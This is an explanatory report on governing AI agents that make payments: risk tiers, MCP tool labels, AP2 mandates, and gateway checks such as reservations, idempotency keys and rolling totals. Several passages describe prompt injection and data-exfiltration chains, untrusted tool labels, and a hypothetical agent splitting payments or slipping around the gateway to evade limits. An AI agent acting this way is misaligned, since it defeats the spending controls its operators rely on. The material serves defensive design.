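The bank calculates the fraud rate over a rolling 90 days by dividing the value of unauthorised or fraudulent online payments by the value of all online payments of that type. It must include fraud losses that it later recovered. To exempt card payments up to €500, a bank with €10 million of online card payments can have at most €1,000 of fraud. To exempt only those up to €100, it can have up to €13,000. The limits for credit transfers are stricter in every band, perhaps because transfers are harder to recover, though the regulation doesn't give that reason.

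A bank whose rate exceeds the limit must report it to its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, the bank loses the exemption for that band until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. An auditor must also check the method and the figures at least once a year. A company could apply similar rules to its own tiers, automatically reducing an agent's freedom when its results get worse.

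Calculating the error rate by value can change which limit applies. The marketplace's hypothetical rate of one wrong call in 10,000 is 0.01% by number, which seems to meet even the strictest card limit. But if the wrong payments were ten times the average size, they would make up about 0.1% of the money, which would qualify only for the €100 band. Small companies also have too few payments to measure their rate reliably. With 1,000 payments of equal size, a single bad one gives a rate of 0.1%, so the company can't tell whether a good record is due to luck.

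The regulation uses something like both a highest score and an average. A payment qualifies as low-risk only if it meets every condition, so one warning sign, such as malware or an unusual spending pattern, disqualifies it. But the bank must also combine the customer's history, location and other factors into a risk score for each payment, which lets several weak signals count together. It seems sensible for a gateway to do the same, with a veto for anything serious and a combined score to catch the rest.

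European rules for calls that move no money broadly match the marketplace's table. A bank may let a customer read a balance without authentication, except on the customer's first online access and when more than 180 days have passed since the last authenticated one. The bank must authenticate a customer who changes payment authority, even if no money moves at that moment, such as by creating or changing a list of trusted payees or a series of recurring payments of a fixed amount. It may then skip authentication for payments to the listed payees and for the payments that follow in the series.

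The precedent has limits. Strong customer authentication tests who gave an instruction, and the fraud rate counts only unauthorised or fraudulent payments. An agent that uses valid credentials to pay the same genuine invoice twice may not raise that rate. If the marketplace borrows the method, it has to count mistaken payments too. The euro amounts are also a loose guide for a business, since the regulation separately exempts secure corporate payment processes, and that exemption isn't tied to those amounts.

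As of early December 2026, newer EU rules have not changed these thresholds. The proposed Payment Services Regulation will cover strong customer authentication, and Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, list authentication among the areas where the PSD3/PSR package introduces new measures. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October. According to The Paypers, Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, and most provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. The detailed figures depend on new technical standards, most of which are due 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force, according to PwC Legal (2026). Any system that uses the €30 or €500 figure should therefore make it easy to change.

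### Why a tool's own label is not proof

A company with hundreds of tools could try to base its tiers on labels the tools already carry. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's author can set four such labels, called "hints" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to call again with the same arguments, and whether it deals with outside parties. If the author sets none of them, the application should assume that the tool makes changes, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

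The server that provides a tool also writes its label, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files or send money anyway. The 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, tells them never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. According to the March post, however, most applications in practice treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction.

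An accurate label can mislead too, because the hints weren't designed around money. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, and its guidance is to mark additive operations as non-destructive. Creating a payment and adding a payee both add records, so a tool author following this guidance could mark both as non-destructive, even though the marketplace puts adding a payee in tier 3. A tool that exports sellers' bank details can also be correctly labelled read-only, even though those details are sensitive.

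Labels are still worth using if the gateway lets a "destructive" label raise a call's tier but never lets a "read-only" label from outside lower it. A dishonest author has little to gain from making a tool look dangerous. To lower a tier, the marketplace should rely on something it controls, such as an API key that the bank has restricted to reading. Anyone relying on the hint about repeat calls should test it first, because an agent that retries a payment after a timeout may pay twice if the hint is wrong.

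The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to examine whether the four hints are adequate, and counts six proposals for changing them. More detailed hints would help honest authors describe payment tools, but a dishonest author could still lie.

### Harmless calls that combine

Tiers rate calls one at a time, but some attacks combine several calls. The March post on MCP cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, follow its instructions and send the private data to the attacker. Researchers have demonstrated such a chain using a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool for running code, even though reading a calendar would look harmless in any list of tiers.

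A payment can itself leak information, because many transfers carry a free-text reference. An agent could look up a seller's bank details, which might be routine for a single seller, and then send one cent to an attacker with those details in the reference. The payment would score close to zero on amount, finality and repetition.

To find such combinations, a company can adapt a method from Mao and colleagues, who divided agent systems into layers such as reasoning, tools, custody and settlement. For every ordered pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who compromised one could do harm in the other while bypassing its defences. They consolidated the results into 12 attack routes. The marketplace's ten calls form 90 ordered pairs, and staff could check whether the earlier call in each pair makes the later one more dangerous. They would quickly notice "change a payee's bank details,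 then pay an invoice". Ninety pairs are manageable, but a company with 200 calls would have 39,800 and would have to group similar calls first. Checking pairs would also miss chains that need three calls.

The warning signs are a payment soon after a change to the payee's details, a sensitive call soon after the agent has read outside material, and a tiny payment with a long reference. Once an agent has read an untrusted email, the gateway can raise the tier of any call that sends money or data out for the rest of that task. To do this, it has to identify which calls belong to the same task. The July revision of MCP removed the protocol's session identifier, so a gateway that used it to group calls now needs an identifier of its own.

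### Payments split to stay below a threshold

The marketplace's tier 3 starts above $10,000. A thief who knows or guesses this threshold has a reason to split up a larger transfer. Nine payments of about $8,900 would send $80,000 to a new payee without any of them reaching tier 3.

An agent may also split a payment with no bad intention, just to finish its task. MCP's 2025 specification recommends that applications pass a tool's error messages back to the language model so that it can retry with corrected values. This helps when the agent has entered a date in the wrong format, but if the message is "amount exceeds $10,000", the agent might plausibly respond by sending two payments of $6,000. There appears to be no published case of a payment agent doing this, so its frequency is unknown. The gateway can make it less likely by replying that the payment is waiting for review and that the agent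 should not resubmit it.

Splitting an invoice into smaller payments is a classification problem because the gateway scores each payment separately. The full value of the invoice should set the tier for every payment towards it. The European Union's (2015) anti-money-laundering directive takes a similar approach. As amended in 2018, it covers art dealers once a transaction "or a series of linked transactions" reaches €10,000. The authentication rules also require a customer who approves a batch of payments to approve the total for the named payees.

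Deciding which payments are linked is the hard part. In February, Europe's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published a draft standard on this, *RTS on criteria for business relationships and occasional transactions* (2026). Payments that share an invoice number are easy to link. The marketplace could also link payments that share a bank account or purchase order, or that came from the same task. Rolling totals, which belong with the enforcement of limits, could catch some of the rest.

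Splitting payments to stay under a threshold tends to leave a visible pattern. Payments bunch just below the threshold, or several smaller payments follow soon after a refusal or a hold. Suppose that 2% of supplier payments used to fall between $9,000 and $10,000, and that the share rose to 6% in the month after the company set its threshold at $10,000. Suppliers may have changed their prices, but someone should read those invoices to check.

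### Tiers that outlive the API they describe

A call's risk tier can also become wrong without the company changing anything. Suppose the marketplace's bank adds an optional "speed" field to its transfer endpoint and makes "instant" the default. The company scored the call when transfers took a day and could be cancelled that afternoon. The agent still sends the same call, but now the money leaves in seconds.

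How much warning a company gets of a change depends on its provider. European banks must give authorised payment providers at least three months' notice of changes to the technical specification of their interfaces, except in emergencies. A company that connects through some other API gets whatever notice its contract provides for. The 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends, but does not require, that a server that supports change notices send one when its list of tools changes. If a tool's behaviour changes but the list stays the same, the server may have nothing to announce. MCP also lets applications keep a copy of the tool list for a period the server specifies, so an agent may be working from an old description even after a change.

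Warning signs that a tool has changed include request or response fields that aren't in the register of tiers, a version number that differs from the one on record, and payments that settle faster than they used to. The marketplace can store a fingerprint of each tool's description (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does) and check it against the current description every day. If the fingerprint differs, the gateway moves the tool's calls up a tier until someone rescores them. The gateway blocks any tool that isn't in the register.

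A fingerprint catches only changes to the description. To find changes in behaviour, someone has to send a small test payment and check how it settles and whether the company can still cancel it. Someone should run this test on each review date, even if the provider has announced no changes, and more often for calls that the gateway allows without human approval.

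## Writing down what the agent may spend

A risk tier determines how the gateway treats a call, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the payment. To check that, the gateway needs a record of what the principal authorised. It can't test a $1,400 payment against an instruction like "Keep the site running over the holidays and don't overspend", though that might be enough for a colleague.

A usable grant of authority names the principal and the employee who approved the terms, because a company can act only through people. It identifies the agent, preferably by a cryptographic key that no other agent holds. It states the purpose, the permitted payees, the payment rail, and the caps for each payment and for the whole period. It also sets an expiry date, so that the authority ends even if nobody remembers to revoke it, and states who can revoke it sooner and how quickly.

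The grant should also specify what happens to a request outside its terms. Otherwise the developer who writes the error message decides, perhaps without realising it, whether the agent gives up, asks a person or tries again with a smaller amount.

### A mandate for server capacity

Suppose the marketplace expects heavy traffic in its December sale and lets its cloud-buying agent purchase extra capacity from Northcloud, an invented supplier. The mandate might contain these terms:

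| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The marketplace, with its head of infrastructure as approver |
| Agent | The cloud-buying agent, identified by its own key |
| Purpose | Extra server capacity for the December sale |
| Goods | One prepaid block of server-hours per order, from Northcloud's standard list |
| Payee | Northcloud |
| Cap per payment | $2,000 |
| Cap for the period | $6,000, in no more than five payments |
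| Rail | One named company card |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| Revocation | By the head of infrastructure or the treasury manager on duty, effective from the next call |
| Outside these terms | The gateway holds the request for the head of infrastructure, and the agent may not resubmit it |

The agent first buys a $1,400 block in the data-centre region where the marketplace's website runs. The payment meets every term and goes through.

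Two days later the agent asks for a larger block at $2,600. The total would be $4,000, well below the period cap, but the request exceeds the per-payment cap, so the gateway holds it.

The agent then buys a $1,900 block in Singapore. The marketplace runs nothing there, so the hours will expire unused. The goods, payee, amount, running total, card and date all fit the mandate, so the gateway approves the payment, as it did the first. Someone will probably then add the region to the mandate, but the next useless purchase may be in the right region and come after the sale has ended. People can write down only the conditions they think of, and each extra condition also blocks some purchases they would have wanted.

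### The five roles in AP2

The marketplace's gateway can enforce this mandate alone, but Northcloud and the card network can't see it there. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for signed mandates that outsiders can check. Google created it in 2025 and has handed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, to keep it independent of any one platform, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The Alliance is using AP2 as a starting point for payment specifications still in development, so details may change.

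They have changed once already. Many articles describe AP2's original "intent" and "cart" mandates, which no longer appear under those names. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has checkout and payment mandates instead, and assigns five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the goods and confirms the order and price.
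- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the means of payment and releases it for an authorised purchase.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which a person reads and approves a mandate.

The trusted surface must not use a language model for any communication or processing. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* explains that the protocol's designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a manipulated model controlled the approval screen, it could display $20 and obtain a signature for $2,000. Merchants, processors and credential providers may use language models, but they must check mandates with deterministic code, much as Davidovic and Tourpe recommend.

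One company may hold several or all five of the roles. For example, the firm that provides the shopping agent could also provide the approval screen and the wallet. That makes AP2 easier to adopt but weakens the protection that comes from different parties checking each other.

### Two mandates and the hash that joins them

The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the agent sends it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent pays. It goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, if there is one, the card network.

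Both mandates have an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits, such as "one block of server-hours from Northcloud, up to $2,000", before anyone has chosen a specific order. A closed mandate authorises one finalised order at one price.

To link the purchase to the payment, the merchant signs the finished order and sends it to the agent. Software then computes a hash of the signed order, the same kind of fingerprint the marketplace keeps of its tool descriptions. Both closed mandates contain this hash. If a thief attaches the payment mandate for the $1,400 block to a different order, the hashes won't match and the processor should refuse the payment.

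The hash also lets payment companies confirm the link without seeing what the customer bought. However, a company could work out the purchase by hashing thousands of likely orders and looking for a match, so the signed order has to include something random. AP2's documents differ slightly on how to do this. The specification bans signature methods that have no random element, whereas the security page allows them if the merchant adds a random value to the order.

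After checking a mandate, the merchant returns a signed checkout receipt and the processor returns a signed payment receipt. Each receipt records success or an error and contains a hash of the closed mandate it refers to. The mandates and receipts show which terms the parties saw, though their weight as legal evidence is a separate question.

### Buying with a person present

In AP2's human-present flow, the agent assembles an order for the $1,400 block and Northcloud signs it. The agent picks a card from those the credential provider offers, drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. The head of infrastructure reads the order and price there and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface then signs the mandates.

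The agent then sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to Northcloud. Northcloud compares the mandate with the current order and starts the payment. Its processor checks the payment mandate and the hash, and the receipts follow. AP2's specification notes that an ordinary web checkout could often replace this flow, since a person approves the final order anyway.

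### Buying while the person is away

In the autonomous flow, the person approves open mandates in advance and leaves. Each open mandate must include the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can turn it into a valid closed mandate, so a thief who copies an open mandate from a log can't spend with it.

When the agent later finds a suitable block and Northcloud signs the order, the agent signs the closed mandates itself. It sends each checker the open mandate to show what the person allowed and the closed one to show what the agent is buying. The merchant checks the limits on goods and sellers. The credential provider and any card network check the limits on payment, and the processor checks that the payment token belongs to this order.

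The agent must reveal only the parts of the open mandate that a checker needs. If the mandate allowed three cloud suppliers, Northcloud would see its own name and not its competitors'. The maximum price is in the payment mandate, which a merchant doesn't normally receive. But a merchant that acts as its own payment processor could see the maximum price and would then know how much the buyer was willing to pay.

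Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as a failure. The checker can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which may bring the person back to approve the finished order directly. If a payment clearly breaks the mandate, the rejection is final. The marketplace wants its gateway to hold the $2,600 request for a person to review, so the gateway has to stop the request before the agent presents it to anyone outside the marketplace.

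All this helps only where both the business and the agent's platform support it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for agent shopping, offers AP2 as an extension, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that the extension is active only if both have adopted it.

### Where the marketplace's mandate doesn't fit

Most of the marketplace's terms have a counterpart in AP2. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on merchants, items, payees, payment instruments, the total budget, and the size, number, frequency and dates of payments. It has no field for the purpose, and the closest substitute is the list of acceptable items.

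The budget is a running total that never resets, so "$6,000 by 31 December" fits, but "$6,000 a month until further notice" would need a new mandate every month or a custom limit that all the checkers support. AP2 also can't spread one list of five blocks across five orders. The marketplace would have to list a single block and set the payment mandate to allow five payments.

AP2 defines the per-payment limit in cents, but its example of that limit reads "100.50". Its budget example reads "1000.00", with no unit stated. If the marketplace wrote its $6,000 budget as 600,000 cents and the checker read the number as dollars, the agent would have a budget of $600,000. Before relying on either limit, the marketplace should send a test payment just above it and confirm that the checker rejects the payment.

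Revocation is the weakest part. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends, but doesn't require, that a shopping agent let its user manage active mandates. AP2 appears to define no procedure for telling every merchant and credential provider that a mandate is no longer valid, so mandates need short lifetimes to limit the problem. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates last one hour. A mandate that runs until the end of December lasts much longer, so the marketplace should also be able to cancel the card.

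### Spending the same mandate twice

An agent with permission to buy one block could try to buy one from each of several suppliers under the same open mandate. AP2 therefore forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule seems to conflict with AP2's recurrence limit, which is meant to let an agent reuse a payment mandate after a successful payment. Recurring payments are presumably an exception, but the rule doesn't say so. Also, if a receipt is lost, the agent can't try again without breaking the rule.

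A more serious problem is that the rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2's designers assume an attacker may control. They suggest keeping the agent's private key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. This is a sound design, but a merchant that receives a mandate can't tell whether the agent's operator has implemented it.

A checker also can't enforce the rule by examining the mandate alone. Spending a mandate doesn't alter it, so its signature, expiry date and caps look just as valid the second time. The checker has to keep a record of what it has already accepted. Under AP2, enforcing budgets and recurrence limits requires a record of earlier payments. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping uses of a single mandate, but are not required to.

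The record also has to be kept where it can cover all of the agent's spending. A merchant sees only its own orders, so the credential provider is better placed to keep it, provided that every payment goes through that provider. If a mandate with a $6,000 budget allowed two cards from different providers that didn't share records, each provider could approve $6,000.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found that an earlier version of AP2 didn't require checkers to ensure that each mandate was used only once. They designed a checkpoint between agents and merchants that stores a one-time number from each mandate until the mandate expires, and rejects any later request with the same number. It also checks that the task, agent, merchant and action match a hash inside the mandate, so that nobody can redirect the mandate to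 another merchant.

In a simulation, the checkpoint stopped every attack and a basic AP2-style check stopped none. That result is unsurprising, because the basic check had no defence against reuse and the team chose attacks that exploited the gap. The checkpoint's speed is more informative. Each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, although the test used a mock merchant. Keeping a record seems to add too little delay to justify leaving it out.

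In version 0.2, an agent can create several closed mandates from one open mandate, each with a new one-time number, so a checker should store the open mandate's identity. If the open mandate allows five payments, the checker also needs a count and a running total, and must keep both correct when several payments arrive at once.

### Other ways to grant limited authority

Banks, card companies and blockchain wallets have other ways to limit what software can spend. These methods differ mainly in who enforces the limit and how much that party knows about the purchase.

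| Grant | Typical limits | Who enforces them | How the user can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Goods, payee, amount, total, dates | Merchant for the goods; credential provider and network for the payment | No standard procedure |
| UK variable recurring payment consent | Payee, amount per payment, totals per period, dates | The payer's bank | Through the bank or the payment provider |
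| OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | Whatever fields the service defines | The service that receives the call | By revoking the token, where the service allows it |
| Single-use card or shared payment token | Amount, expiry, often one merchant | Card issuer or token provider | By cancelling the card or token |
| Smart-wallet allowance | Currency, amount, sometimes a total per period | Code on the blockchain | By sending a blockchain transaction |

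With a UK variable recurring payment, the customer approves a set of limits once at their own bank, and a payment provider can then send payments within them without asking again. GoCardless sells this kind of capped bank payment. If the marketplace set a limit of £6,000 a month and the agent had spent £5,000, the bank would refuse a further £1,500. The bank keeps the running total itself, so the limit holds even if the agent is compromised. But the bank doesn't know whether the money is buying server-hours in the right region. Availability is also limited, because the UK's largest banks first had to offer these payments for transfers between a customer's own accounts, and payments to businesses have depended on commercial agreements.

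OAuth is the usual system for issuing the scoped tokens that banks give to apps. An ordinary OAuth permission may be as vague as "payments". The Rich Authorization Requests extension, published in 2023, lets an app request specific permission, such as to pay €123.50 to a named account. The user approves the details and the service ties them to the token. The extension standardises the format of the request, but each bank or industry scheme has to define the payment fields and check payments against them, or the details won't limit what the app can spend.

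A single-use card is a simpler way to limit losses. The company asks its card issuer for a number that works for one purchase up to $2,000, and the issuer declines anything larger. Stripe's shared payment tokens similarly restrict a payment to one seller, a maximum amount and a set period. Neither checks what is in the order. Both can work alongside AP2, in which the credential provider already releases a payment token after checking the mandate. A card limit would be a useful backup for the marketplace, because an error in the gateway's mandate check would then cost no more than $2,000 per card.

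On a blockchain, the code that holds the money can enforce the limit. The basic allowance on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, lets another address withdraw up to a set amount of a token. It has no expiry date and doesn't restrict who finally receives the money, and some apps ask for an unlimited allowance so they don't have to ask again. Smart wallets, which run their own code, can add a daily or monthly cap and an end date. A transfer above the cap fails no matter what the agent was told, unless a bug in the code lets it through.

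A bank, card issuer or blockchain can reliably enforce a spending limit without the agent's cooperation. Only AP2 gives the merchant a signed list of goods to check, but it depends on several companies doing their checks properly.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact terms and that nobody has changed them since. Whether it also shows that a particular person approved them depends on whose key it is. In one AP2 arrangement, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer gave the user. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user consents on its approval screen. The merchant then relies on the provider's claim that the customer agreed, so it needs a reason to trust that provider.

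Approval also offers less protection than it seems to, because the shopping agent drafts the terms. Under AP2, the agent should tell the person how it understands the task, and the person must confirm this. But if the agent drafts a limit of $20,000 instead of $2,000 and the head of infrastructure misses the extra zero, the signature is still valid. Prompt injection could produce the same draft, and red-team researchers have examined AP2 for weaknesses of this kind.

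Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A mandate can provide all three for the Singapore block. It can show that the agent had authority to buy a block and that the order was within its limits, even though the purchase was worthless.

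In an autonomous purchase, the person signs only the limits and the agent signs the final order. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore claims too much when it presents signed proof of intent as the answer to agents that hallucinate and make an incorrect purchase. The security page's claim is easier to defend, that the limits bound the worst-case harm when a model chooses badly. For the December mandate, that worst case is $6,000 spent on capacity nobody uses.

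Card companies are building similar records of consent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a plan to let participants in a card payment see what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released the framework as a draft for comment. American Express published a framework on 13 October. Under it, customers approve instructions such as the merchant and maximum budget before the agent receives a payment credential. The framework had no live integrations then, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

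American Express also plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. But it warns that claims may be unavailable when those instructions are subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". A customer who wants the best hotel can approve a price limit and a list of acceptable hotels. If those limits don't capture what the customer means by "best", the customer needs to see the agent's choice before it pays.

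## Enforcing limits before money moves

A mandate only records what an agent may spend, so the gateway has to apply it to each call before money leaves the company's account. Suppose the marketplace's invoice agent requests a $300 payment to a label printer. Its cap is $5,000 a day, and it has already spent $4,600 (these figures, like all the marketplace's limits below, are invented).

### One call through the gateway

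| Step | What the gateway checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the agent | The call carries a valid credential that belongs to the invoice agent | Deny |
| 2. Validate the request | The amount is a positive number in a stated currency, and no required field is missing | Deny and name the faulty field |
| 3. Match the mandate | A current mandate covers this agent, purpose, payee and amount | Do what the mandate specifies |
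| 4. Check the payee | The bank account matches the company's record and hasn't changed recently | Hold |
| 5. Reserve the amount | $300 fits under every cap that applies | Hold |
| 6. Apply velocity limits | The agent hasn't made too many calls in the past minute, hour or day | Deny |
| 7. Run fraud and sanctions checks | The payment fits the usual pattern and the payee isn't on a sanctions list | Hold |
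| 8. Decide | The call's risk tier allows it without a person | Hold or deny, depending on the tier |

The order of the steps depends partly on what information each one needs. The gateway has to identify the agent before it can find the right mandate, and it can't check a payee that the request doesn't name.

The first two checks are also fast and need little shared data, so the gateway can reject a forged call before it does any slower work. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that charges agents for access to data. The prototype rejected forged or malformed payment tokens in about 20 milliseconds on average, because they failed before any database lookup. Requests in the test of reused tokens took about 135 milliseconds.

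The reservation comes before the fraud and sanctions checks because those may call an outside service and take a second or more, during which another call could spend the same money if it weren't reserved. However, a payment that later fails the fraud check briefly takes up part of the cap, so a legitimate payment may have to wait.

Velocity limits should count denied calls as well as successful ones, or an attacker could test hundreds of amounts to find the caps. If a person releases a held call three hours later, the gateway should repeat the mandate, payee and sanctions checks before it sends the money, since any of the results may have changed.

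### Keeping the limits and the bank key away from the agent

A prompt injection could override a spending limit written in the agent's prompt, such as "never spend more than $5,000 a day". Even a model that always followed its prompt couldn't apply the limit alone, because other copies of the agent may be spending from the same budget. Ordinary code outside the model can read the shared total and check each payment against the limit in the same way every time.

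Limits that come with agent software may not cap spending either. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overran their budgets for model usage, the largest costing about $2,150. It also tested five existing set-ups on a task that made the agent keep retrying, and all five overspent in every one of 30 trials. Three limited steps or turns rather than money, and another checked the cost only after the call. Khan's own tool, which sets aside the estimated cost before each call, never overspent. But in a single-agent test, a four-line counter using the same estimates did just as well, so accounting for the cost before the call seems to matter more than how sophisticated the tool is. The 30 trials were nearly identical, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent results.

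The gateway's limits work only if every payment goes through it. An agent that holds the bank's API key can skip all eight steps, and a single successful prompt injection could make it do so. The gateway should therefore hold the key, and the agent should get a credential that only the gateway accepts. The bank can help by refusing calls from any network address other than the gateway's. The company also has to look for less obvious routes around the gateway, such as a saved card number, or an email inbox where the agent could receive a password-reset link for the bank's website.

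*AESP* (Wang, 2026) states the same condition explicitly in its design for agents that pay from blockchain wallets. The design's guarantee is void if an agent can directly reach the code that signs transactions. The signing code must also read the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because a compromised agent could describe a $5,000 transfer as a $5 one. The agent must not be able to change the stored policies or spending totals, since resetting a total to zero gets around a spending cap as effectively as raising the cap.

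### Two payments at the same moment

A naive cap check reads the amount already spent, adds the new payment and compares the result with the cap. Suppose two copies of the invoice agent each ask to pay $300 at the same moment. Both checks read $4,600 as the amount already spent, calculate a new total of $4,900 and pass. The gateway sends both payments, and the day's spending reaches $5,200, which is over the cap.

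To prevent this, the gateway keeps a second figure for money it has reserved for unfinished payments. If S is the amount spent, R the amount reserved, a the new payment and C the cap, the gateway accepts the payment only if:

S + R + a ≤ C

When the gateway accepts a request, it adds a to R in the same step as the comparison. This step must be atomic, meaning the database finishes the comparison and the update before any other request can use those figures. For the first request, 4,600 + 0 + 300 = 4,900, so the gateway accepts it and R becomes 300. For the second, 4,600 + 300 + 300 = 5,200, so the gateway stops it. When the first payment succeeds, the gateway moves $300 from R to S, which leaves their sum unchanged.

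Khan reproduced the race with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units for model usage. Each call used 23 units. Without a lock on the budget, all three agents passed the check in every one of 30 trials, spending 69 units in total each time. With a lock and a reservation, the agents never overspent in 30 trials. However, only one of the three got through, although the budget had room for two, because the system reserved a cautious 31 units for each call. Reserving too much should be less of a problem for invoices, whose amounts the gateway knows in advance, than for card purchases that may include a tip or a currency conversion.

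If the marketplace runs its gateway on several servers, they need to either use the same totals or each have their own share of the cap. Splitting the cap is safe but can be wasteful. When Khan split the 60 units into three shares of 20, every share was smaller than the 31-unit reservation, so no agent could run.

### When the gateway may release a reservation

The gateway may release a reservation only when the payment is certain not to happen, either because the gateway denied the call before sending anything or because the bank returned a final rejection. A timeout is not enough, because the bank may have made the payment and its reply may have been lost.

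*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, applies this rule to budgets for computing resources. The system records each reservation before it contacts an outside service, so the record survives a crash. It never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a crash as evidence that nothing happened, and if it can't determine the outcome, it charges the full reserved amount. Wang's design also keeps the reservation once a signed transaction has left the signing code, because the agent could still send that transaction to the blockchain.

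Letting every reservation expire after ten minutes would free part of the cap while some payments may still be on their way. The gateway hasn't sent held calls yet, so it can give each one a deadline, deny it when the deadline passes and then safely release the reservation. Until then, a burst of held calls can use up the cap and block legitimate payments. If the gateway released the reservations earlier, though, a payment might no longer fit under the cap by the time a person approves it. A short deadline reduces the blocking, and the marketplace could also limit the share of the budget that held calls may occupy.

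### A timeout and a retry

At 10:00:00, the gateway sends the bank a $300 payment for invoice 7731. The bank pays, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. At 10:00:30, the gateway reports a timeout, and the agent tries again because its task is to get the invoice paid. Unless something blocks the duplicate payment, the printer receives $600.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique label that the sender attaches to a payment and repeats on every retry. The bank stores the label with the result of the first request, and when a retry arrives with the same label, the bank returns that result instead of paying again. The gateway can then count the original $300 as spent without making a second reservation.

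The gateway should create each payment's idempotency key, because an agent that restarts its task may generate a new key, and the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. The gateway can build the key from fixed details such as the supplier, invoice number and instalment. It should leave out the amount, because otherwise an agent that changes $300 to $299 on a retry would get a new key and pay twice. If a request repeats a key with a different amount, the gateway should refuse it.

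APEX adds a useful safeguard by giving each charge its own reference. If the agent retries with the same key, APEX returns the earlier result. It refuses a retry that uses a different key for a charge the agent has already paid. In the test, all ten repeated requests returned the original result. However, Uddin and colleagues simulated the payments on a single machine and left concurrent use across several machines to future work.

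Banks and payment companies may delete idempotency keys after a set period, so the gateway needs its own permanent record of paid invoices. If a bank doesn't support keys, the gateway has to look up the payment's status before it resends anything, and hold the retry if it can't find out. A key also won't prevent a duplicate payment when a supplier sends the same bill again under a new invoice number.

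### Ten payments of $950

Suppose the gateway holds any payment of $1,000 or more to a recently added payee. A thief who has gotten an account onto the approved list sends ten invoices of $950 each. None reaches the threshold, so the agent pays out $9,500.

A rolling total for each payee catches this. Before each payment, the gateway adds up everything it has paid or reserved for that payee over the past seven days. With a limit of $3,000, the first three payments total $2,850 and pass. The fourth would bring the total to $3,800, so the gateway holds it, and the company loses $2,850 at most. Because the total includes reservations, the thief can't get around the limit by sending all ten invoices at once.

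Spending limits should apply over a rolling period. If a $5,000 daily cap resets at midnight, a thief can spend $5,000 at 23:59 and another $5,000 two minutes later. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, a guide from a US bank that issues cards, describes daily limits that cover the previous 24 hours. By contrast, the daily, weekly and other date-based limits in Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* start at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York.

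A thief with ten bank accounts could send one invoice from each and stay under every payee's limit. The marketplace therefore also needs one total for all recently added payees, one for each agent and one for the whole company. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that does this efficiently for spending on AI models. It stores spending once, by user, model and period, and calculates the total for every cap from those records, so a new monthly cap immediately counts money spent earlier in the month. The marketplace could store payments by agent, payee and hour in the same way. But the gateway must reserve each payment against all the relevant totals or none of them, because a crash halfway through would otherwise leave the totals inconsistent.

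*AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, puts a budget in a signed token. As with an AP2 mandate, the budget sets only a maximum, and other software has to track the running total.

### When two policies disagree

Wang's design, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP), combines many of these limits in one policy engine. The engine takes the agent's active policies one at a time and makes eight checks:

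1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time is within the permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of action is on the approved list.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the policy requires review of the first one.
7. The wallet will keep its minimum balance.
8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets, including money already reserved.

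The eighth check also reserves the amount in all three budgets, and the engine processes no other request between the check and the reservation. The engine approves a payment that passes all eight checks under at least one policy and sends any other payment to a person.

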